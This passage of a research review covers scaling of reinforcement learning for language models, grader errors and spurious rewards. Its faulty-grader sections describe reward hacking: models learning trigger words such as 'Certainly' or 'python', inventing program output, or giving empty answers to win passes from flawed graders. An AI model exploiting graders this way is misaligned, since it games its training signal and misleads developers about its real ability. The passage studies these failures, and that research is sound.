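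A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that it had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training when it trained Grok 4. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, but he thought another millionfold increase was not feasible. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and a million times that compute would require 200 billion.

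In the first version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, Ord expected one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase. In the November version, he allows for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. After that, he expects most gains from this kind of training to depend on longer thinking, which makes the models more expensive to use.

### One bit at the end of a long attempt

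In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord attributes RL's poor returns to infrequent feedback. Pre-training gives a model feedback on every token, while RL may give it a right-or-wrong score only after thousands of tokens.

The essay measures feedback in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. But a model late in pre-training can already guess much of what comes next, so each token gives it only about 3 bits of new information. This agrees with Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, which converts from natural logarithms to 2.8 bits.

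A model that writes 10,000 tokens to solve a maths problem and then learns only whether its answer was right receives at most one bit of information. It would receive about 30,000 bits from training on 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. For a long programming task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is three million to one. The model receives a full bit only when it succeeds half the time. The result carries about 0.47 bits when the success rate is 10% and 0.08 bits when it is 1%, because failure is then more predictable.

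These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less. The comparison also overstates pre-training's advantage, since much of the surprise in ordinary text is random and teaches the model nothing it can reuse. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, 1.82 of the 1.97 is a floor no model can get below. That leaves about 0.2 bits per token to learn from and reduces the ratio in the maths example from 30,000 to about 2,000, which is still large.

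A more important reply, which Ord accepts, is that some bits are more valuable than others. Knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, so the verdicts on them contained at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, yet its AIME accuracy rose by 62 points. So few bits were presumably enough because the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

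Scoring partial success can also give more than one bit of information per attempt, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information will limit the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but practising one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. GPT-3 and GPT-4, by contrast, had abilities that surprised even their developers. As RL takes over from pre-training, Ord expects fewer such surprises, and he expects high scores on the skills that companies train to be weaker evidence of other abilities.

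### Ceilings in a controlled study

OpenAI's charts do not show what a different method or a longer run would have produced. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems. For comparison, they put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours on older chips, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, which would place it near the top of the table of costs.

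They found that accuracy on 1,000 held-back problems followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for RL, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model reaches 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The first two tenfold increases in compute therefore add 41 percentage points each, and the third adds 8.

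Ord assumes that his straight lines are the central part of an S-curve, where the curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis. If so, extending them would be too optimistic for a single run, because the returns from each tenfold increase eventually fall.

But the ceiling applies only to a particular model, dataset and method, and developers can change all three. Khatri and colleagues tried many such changes.

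| Change | Ceiling | Speed of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the compute |
| Longer answers during training | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | 52% to 61% in an early version of the method | Not always faster |
| Writing new answers while the model is still updating | About the same | Much faster |
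| Different ways of scaling the advantages | About the same | About the same |

The arithmetic matters because one program writes the answers and another trains the model, and small rounding differences between them distort the updates. The formula that converts scores into updates also changed the ceiling considerably in early tests. But the division is less clean than the table suggests. When the team combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed.

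A developer who compares methods in short runs can easily pick the wrong one, since longer answers and larger batches look worse at first. The curve helps avoid this mistake. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it correctly predicted the next 50,000 and gave a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the kind of curve researchers use for pre-training, predicted that the same run would eventually reach 100%, or 74% when the team left out some of the early data.

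The held-back test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Accuracy on the AIME, a more independent measure, also rose with compute in the main runs. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while accuracy on the held-back problems kept improving, so a developer who watched only the held-back problems would have thought training was still working.

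### A successor with two model families

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such forecasts also hold for tasks outside the training data. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to 200 steps of RL, and the two fitted almost equally well. They then trained for another 150 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The performance of a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while that of a model trained on maths and some programming flattened out in line with the S-curve. So a developer may be unable to tell early in a run whether a ceiling is near.

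The forecasts were reliable for maths, but less so for programming and planning. The effect of maths training on other tasks also depended on the model. The team trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same maths problems, and on many tasks outside maths, one improved while the other got worse. These results fit Ord's suspicion about breadth, although the models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters and the runs were short.

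The study also offers evidence on whether RL sharpens existing abilities or creates new ones. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before RL and 2.66 after. About 13% of its answers after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of its 16 answers to the same question before RL. These strategies may not be new to the model, since more answers sampled before RL might have included them.

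As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models solved fewer problems than their base models on most maths tests when both had 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. RL can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves in practice, and seems most likely to do so where the base model rarely succeeds.

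### What the tasks cost

Maths problems with answer keys are cheap compared with the tasks developers need to teach a model office work or programming. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments. Some hire programmers to build copies of websites such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise ordering food without placing real orders. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

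Total spending is growing, however. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, enough to pay for 50,000 such websites.

Running the tasks also costs money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* considers a task that a model attempts 64 times, using 500,000 tokens each time. At $15 per million tokens, the task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses it in five runs. Mechanize concludes that developers should also spend a lot on making each task good, since a bad one wastes that compute. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the result depends on the assumed price. At $1.50 per million, the total would be $240. The basic point still seems right, because a task with a faulty scorer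 costs as much to run as a good one.

If developers spent another $2,400 on building each task, $1 billion would buy about 420,000 tasks. That is several times the number of questions DeepSeek listed for R1, and the tasks would be much longer and more varied. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to stop the largest companies soon. Finding enough people who can write good tasks in specialised fields may be harder than finding the money.

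### How long a set of tasks lasts

A developer who wants to use each task only once will get through a fixed set quickly. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 52,000 maths problems. One pass took around 1,500 GPU-hours, or less than a day on the 80 GPUs they used for most runs.

Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same problems, and accuracy on held-back problems continued to rise through many passes. To save compute, they permanently removed any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time, so the training set shrank as the model improved. In Yue and colleagues' experiment with only 2,000 problems, progress on unseen problems had slowed sharply after 150 steps. The number of problems probably explains part of the difference, but the models and methods differed too. Khatri and colleagues did not vary the number of problems, so their results do not show how much a larger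 set would have raised the ceiling.

Commercial developers seem to repeat tasks less. In a discussion published by Mechanize, a speaker says that a typical run uses a single task perhaps a couple of times. The speaker adds that developers buy many cheaper tasks for training and pay more per task for the tests their researchers rely on, which need to be less noisy. If this is right, the training signal is often less reliable than the tests used to judge the results. Random errors in that signal are tolerable because they partly average out, but errors from a loophole that recurs in many tasks would not.

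An obvious way to get more tasks is to have models write them. This is easy for puzzles and arithmetic, because a program can generate a problem with its answer. It is much harder for a realistic job, where the model must invent a situation, set up the files and tools, and write a scorer that accepts every good solution and rejects bad ones. A human can check a sample, but Redwood Research pointed out that it is difficult to check whether an environment is reasonable.

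Partial automation is more plausible than a sudden switch to full automation. A model that writes the first draft of an environment saves an engineer time, even if she has to repair the scorer. But better environments helped drive progress in 2024 and 2025, so further improvements may be necessary just to maintain that pace. They would speed progress up only if models improved environments, or cut their cost, faster than the need for harder ones grew.

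### Buying skills one at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the market for environments to argue against rapid progress. Whole companies exist to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, while people do not need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do most human work is not close.

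Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image classification problem that his field could easily train a model to solve. Patel thinks this misses why employers value people. The next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and tomorrow the biologist will have another small task that nobody has collected data for. Building a training pipeline for each laboratory and task would cost more than it saved.

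Patel considers two replies. The first is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools but says most jobs depend on knowledge specific to a company. The second is that today's training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn as people do. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied researchers for decades. He adds that companies would not need to teach models to make slides if they expected this to happen soon.

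In a reply, one of his readers challenges the idea that each model has to learn like a person. With enough varied environments, RL might teach a general ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, much as pre-training on varied text taught general knowledge. The model could then handle a new job by taking notes, without any change to its network. And even if AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, a company can have tens of thousands of copies gathering that experience at once. The reader concedes that this would not work for something like winning a war, which nobody can practise many times in parallel.

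Patel is right that the spending is evidence of weak generalisation today. A company that expected training on a few tools to cover all the others would not buy hundreds of websites. But his dilemma leaves out the possibility that each environment slightly improves performance on similar tasks. A company would then still buy many environments, but each would cover more than one skill. Deciding between these views would require training a model on increasing numbers of environments and testing it on kinds of work it has never practised. Cheng and colleagues found mixed transfer after training on one or two subjects, which favours Patel's view but does not test the claim about variety.

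Patel is mistaken on one supporting point, that RL has no well-fitted public trend like the one for pre-training. He cites Ord's millionfold estimate as the best available substitute, but Khatri and colleagues had published such a trend two months earlier, though only for relatively small models and mostly for maths.

### Whether progress slowed in 2026

Epoch AI made a forecast similar to Ord's. It expected RL compute for reasoning models to grow quickly until it caught up with the rest of training, and then to grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. It said progress in reasoning might slow then too. By Ord's reading of the charts, a fourfold increase in RL compute adds about 9 points on the AIME. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3, which OpenAI made in months, added about 15.

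Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, is a rough check. The scores below come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Date | Index score | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
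| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The rates depend on which models are compared, and Epoch's scores differ slightly between editions. Epoch's trend lines are steadier, rising about 15 points a year from April 2024 in one analysis and about 14 points a year from September 2024 in a later one. Neither the table nor the trend lines show a slowdown by September 2026, almost a year after Ord's essay.

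This is evidence against the view that frontier progress as a whole would stall within a year. It is weaker evidence against Ord, who allowed for another jump or two and expected later gains to come from longer thinking. The index cannot isolate the effect of RL, because new models also differ in pre-training, data, training methods and how much they think before answering. It also doesn't adjust for cost, so it would look the same if developers had kept up the pace by using many more tokens per answer, in which case Ord would have been right. To test his claim, researchers would need to compare models with different amounts of RL at the same number of tokens per answer, but companies keep most of the necessary data confidential.

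The index is also a proxy, since it is built from benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from its own work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then had the two highest scores on the index. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

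## Experiments with deliberately faulty graders

Developers rarely know how often their graders make mistakes, because finding out would take a better grader. Researchers avoid this problem by adding mistakes to a grader that is almost always right. They train a model on the corrupted scores and then test it with the original, accurate grader. A proxy can be wrong surprisingly often and still improve a model if its mistakes are random. Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage, even if they are rare at first.

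### One number for a grader's quality

A grader that gives only passes and fails can go wrong in two ways. It can fail a right answer (a *false negative*), as when the key says 1/2 and the program rejects 0.5. It can also pass a wrong answer (a *false positive*), as when a set of tests misses a bug. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. *Youden's index* is the difference between them:

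J = TPR − FPR

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and so does one that passes everything. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors and gives error rates for two real graders on MATH-500. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

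### How J sets the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when developers combine such a grader with GRPO, the group-based method behind R1-Zero. They simplified the problem by following one prompt at a time and assuming that the model writes a large number of answers to it. If p is the share of wrong answers, the argument goes as follows:

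1. The grader passes a share q of all answers, where q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p.
2. In GRPO's formula for the advantage, the mean reward is q and, for rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
3. The average advantage of a right answer is therefore (TPR − q)/σ, which simplifies to Jp/σ. The average advantage of a wrong answer is (FPR − q)/σ, or −J(1 − p)/σ.
4. The difference between the two, which the researchers call the *fitness gap*, is J/σ.
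5. The share of wrong answers changes at a rate of −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]², where η is the learning rate.

While the model still gives some right and some wrong answers, everything in the last formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and the size of J affects only how long that takes. If J is zero, the share of wrong answers drifts without direction, and if J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

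Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and the grader passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. J is 0.6, the grader passes 60% of all answers, and σ is 0.49, so the fitness gap is 1.22. A perfect grader would pass half the answers, which gives a σ of 0.5 and a gap of 2. Training with the faulty grader still favours right answers, but the fitness gap is about 61% as large as with a perfect grader.

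The term [p(1 − p)]² is zero when p is 1, as expected, since GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves. With a perfect grader, a model learns fastest from problems it gets right half the time. On a problem it gets right 10% of the time, the share of wrong answers falls about a fifth as fast.

### Testing the threshold

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote against accurate tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. After two passes over the problems, they measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved, without flipping any verdicts. The model had solved 12.8% before training.

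| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction at zero, as the theory predicts. Training with a grader only slightly worse than a coin toss almost eliminated the model's ability to write working programs.

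The team found the same pattern with a different model, task and algorithm. They used PPO to train DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy started at about 24%. It rose to 63–64% when J was positive, stayed near 21–22% when J was close to zero, and fell to 1–3% when J was negative.

On GSM8K, a grader with a J of 0.3 brought the model to about the same accuracy as a perfect grader did, which supports the claim that random errors only slow learning. The results do not settle whether this holds for coding, because graders with a J of 0.3 produced less than half the full gain in the same number of steps, and the team did not train for longer to see whether the gap would close.

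False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, and the formula for the fitness gap suggests why. On a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, a grader that fails 70% of correct programs but never passes a wrong one has a fitness gap of 1.56. A grader that passes every correct program and 70% of wrong ones has a gap of only 0.68, because the wrong programs that pass outnumber the correct ones. The difference matters most on the hard problems that developers need for further progress, because nearly all attempts at them are wrong.

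In other experiments, this tolerance for random errors varied between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. With a KL penalty, the theory predicts that training settles on a mixture of right and wrong answers, and that a lower J worsens the final result as well as slowing progress.

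### Mistakes that a model can learn

The main objection to the threshold result is that it assumes random errors, so that every wrong answer to a problem has the same chance of passing. Real graders usually make *systematic* errors, which depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to get wrong answers accepted by including that feature, which it could not do if the errors were random.

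*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can generate any number of these and calculate the correct answers, so the researchers could track true accuracy throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, sampling four answers to each of 64 new sums per step, and introduced one kind of error at a time.

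| Error planted in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
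| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered accuracy by a few points in most runs, although OLMo3 reached only about 80% when the grader rejected half of its right answers at random. Systematic false negatives did little harm, because the models learned to avoid the formatting mark that triggered them and then improved as usual. In a more extreme test, where the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at the sums, but more slowly.

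Systematic false positives were much worse. When the grader passed near misses, almost every answer passed by about step 50. The model then had nothing left to learn from, and its accuracy stopped improving well below the level that accurate grading produced. Much the same happened when the grader rewarded the word "Certainly". The model began otherwise sensible solutions with the word and then earned full marks whether or not it made a mistake.

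The word "python" caused a collapse because the models began to write Python programs, which they could not run, and made up the output, instead of simply adding the word to their usual solutions. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The grader passed this answer, and training made such answers more common.

### Why J failed to predict this

Egashira and colleagues tested dozens of three-word phrases to find out what separates harmless triggers from disastrous ones. Each phrase already appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo3's answers, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model with each one as the trigger for a false pass. For each phrase they calculated a *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing it would earn from an accurate grader. It is positive if answers with the phrase tend to be better than the model's other answers to the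 same question.

| Phrase that earned a pass | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The model wrote "to the result" when adding numbers correctly, so rewarding the phrase led to a plateau. It wrote "reason step by" when repeating its instructions, and rewarding that phrase taught it to repeat them endlessly without giving an answer. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers but was less common, and the model stopped using it before the false passes could have much effect.

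The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, so a developer who measured error rates before training would have seen almost no difference between the two graders. Each passed every right answer and very roughly one in eight wrong ones, giving a J of almost 0.9, so either would have looked excellent by that measure.

J fails to predict these results partly because it changes during training. As a model learns the trigger, the false-positive rate rises and J falls towards zero, which explains the plateaus. It does not explain the collapses, because a grader that passes every right answer cannot have a J below zero, so the threshold result predicts a standstill at worst. The theory treats all wrong answers alike, but the "python" grader rewarded one kind, invented program output, as much as a correct solution. Training strengthens both behaviours,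 and the wrong one can displace the right one if it is more common or easier to produce.

A further experiment supports this explanation. When "python" earned a false pass only 80% of the time, correct solutions had a small advantage again, and training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with an accurate grader.

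The danger also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that error did it no harm. But it collapsed in most of the tests where near misses passed, whereas the other two models had only stopped improving. A lower error rate is not necessarily safer either. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it passed fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse than when it accepted them on both sides, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

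Using an accurate grader for one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

The researchers chose the errors by hand and tested them on a single arithmetic task, so the results do not show how often real graders have such loopholes. They found the same three outcomes with a 32-billion-parameter model, which suggests that larger models are not automatically safer. Developers would have to know which of the grader's mistakes a model will discover, and they cannot learn this from an average error rate.

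### Mistakes that nobody planted

Training with real graders has produced similar collapses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model used as a judge tended to pass answers that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs from the model being graded consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

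*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language model judge by training several small models on the same maths problems and averaging their scores over six maths tests.

| Model | Before RL | Language model judge | Rule-based checker | Rule-based checker, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
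| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 29.6 | 41.1 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 53.2 |

The rule-based checker gave better results than the judge every time, and training with the judge left the Llama model worse than before. During training, the corrected version sent a sample of the answers rejected by the rules to a small language model to estimate how many were right, and reduced the penalty for rejection accordingly. This added about two points.

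Cai and colleagues also made the grader's errors depend on the format of the answer. It passed 20% of wrong answers, and it failed 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. The grader still passed right answers more often than wrong ones in every format (J was at least 0.35), but the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3 to 17.6. With their correction, it rose to 31.9.

A wrong answer key also causes systematic error, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. Earlier studies had reported that models learned nearly as well from entirely wrong keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Gupta and Joshi put the share at 16.4% in one such dataset. When Zhu and Kang removed the right answers, models trained on the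 remaining wrong ones did 8% to 10% worse on maths tests than models trained on clean data. Real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% when the task was turning questions into database queries.

Developers without an answer key can build one by treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that this works at first and then fails. As training strengthens the model's wrong answers, they more often become the most common, so the key gets worse and reinforces them further. When the researchers hid the key's wrong entries, training became stable. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar run in which the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in around 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

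### Random rewards that raised maths scores

In Zhu and Kang's experiments, models trained with wrong answer keys did only 8% to 10% worse than models trained with correct ones. That gap seems too small if the models were learning from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had reported an even stranger result a year earlier in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with five different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before this training.

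| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A coin toss has a J of zero, so according to the threshold result, the model should have learned nothing from these rewards.

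The effect was mostly limited to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo2 models usually stayed about the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and OLMo2 improved significantly only with correct ones. The effect also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a gain of about 10 points, compared with 15 for correct rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

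Researchers have offered three main explanations, which are partly compatible.

Training with random rewards strengthened a habit Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. The model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, although it could not run the code. Before training, its answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Shao and colleagues produced much of the gain without training by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by more than 21 points.

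Rewarding the word "python" ruined the models that Egashira and colleagues trained on decimal sums, but it improved Qwen2.5-Math's results on MATH-500 when Shao and colleagues rewarded nothing else. Unlike the other models, Qwen2.5-Math was good at predicting a program's output. But code cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's MATH-500 score rose just as much as before when Shao and colleagues rewarded a particular wrong answer only if it contained no Python.

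Random rewards favour no answer on average, so they cannot by themselves explain why a model's existing habits grow stronger. Shao and colleagues traced this bias to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move during the updates on one batch. If the limit is 20%, then once the probability has moved by more than 20% of its starting value, the algorithm ignores updates that would move it further but still applies updates that would move it back. A token that starts at 90% can fall by that much but cannot rise by that much, because its probability would exceed 100%. Clipping therefore blocks only downward updates to that token, which makes the model's most likely behaviour more likely still. When the team removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, though some runs drifted up or down by chance.

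Other researchers dispute how much this matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads probability over different answers. Gupta and Joshi describe research that found that the bias from clipping was too small to act as a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improved. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave models strings of random tokens and random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, which suggests that the prompt brings out a way of working that random updates can then strengthen.

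Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the test questions during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated calculations that no model could have seen. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, but its results were unstable with random rewards and collapsed quickly when only wrong answers were rewarded. After training with correct rewards, it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model, so the training did more than bring out what the model could already do within 16 tries.

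The weak results on the 2025 AIME are consistent with contamination, but a model that has seen many worked solutions to competition problems may remember particular answers, a general way of solving such problems, or both, and these are hard to separate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still did well when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it could not have done by simply recalling answers. But it stopped using code when they reworded the same questions as a different story.

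Part of the gain may also reflect a starting score that understated the original model's ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of improved reasoning, a trained model should at least outscore the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to its prompt that adding meaningless placeholder text could raise its score considerably.

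### What a rising score can prove

A rise in a test score during training does not show that the reward taught the model anything. When coin tosses decide the reward, its average stays at about one half whatever the model writes, so the test score rose in these experiments while the proxy did not. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues conclude that large gains on Qwen models can appear without any real improvement in capability.

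This weakens a large part of the published evidence on RL with verifiable rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, using questions written after the model's training data was collected, and comparing the results against a run with random rewards. If random rewards produce most of the gain, a developer can credit the grader with at most the remainder.

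Some of the experiments with faulty graders pass this test better than others. Egashira and colleagues used newly generated sums and two model families. Rad and colleagues relied on a Qwen model for their coding experiment, but their grader with a J of zero passed half of all programs regardless of quality, so its reward was random. The model gained 0.6 points with that grader and 8.0 with the accurate one, so nearly all of the improvement on those coding problems came from the reward.

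## Rubrics marked by a model: medical and scientific answers

In the experiments with faulty graders, researchers could always go back to an accurate one, but no accurate grader exists for a question such as a parent's about a feverish child. A good reply has to be correct, complete, safe and clear, and two good replies may have no sentences in common. Since 2025, developers have trained models on such questions using *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted criteria specific to each question. A language model marks each criterion, and the weighted marks become the reward.

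Training a model on rubric scores given by another model is the most direct attempt to build a proxy for tasks that have no answer key. It has raised scores on rubric-based tests, including tests whose rubrics and graders were not used in training. It is less clear that the answers get better. In medicine, strong models that judge the answers without a rubric have tended to prefer those given before this training.

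### From criteria to a reward

The best-known rubrics belong to HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for its 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion either adds points for something a reply should contain or subtracts points for a fault. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that models generated most of the conversations, that the median conversation has 11 criteria, and that GPT-4.1 marks the replies.

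Paying physicians to write rubrics for tens of thousands of training questions is too expensive, so a model usually writes them, often from a reference answer. One example question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is risky.

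The table shows four of the rubric's seven criteria and how two invented answers would do on them. One answer calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it. The other recommends 150 units and explains the risks, but does not show the calculation.

| Criterion | Points | Full dose | Cautious dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula for the total amount | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
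| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | 4 | No | Yes |
| Fails to mention the risks of overcorrection | −1 | Yes | No |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

R = (points for desired criteria met + points for faults avoided) / total points, ignoring minus signs

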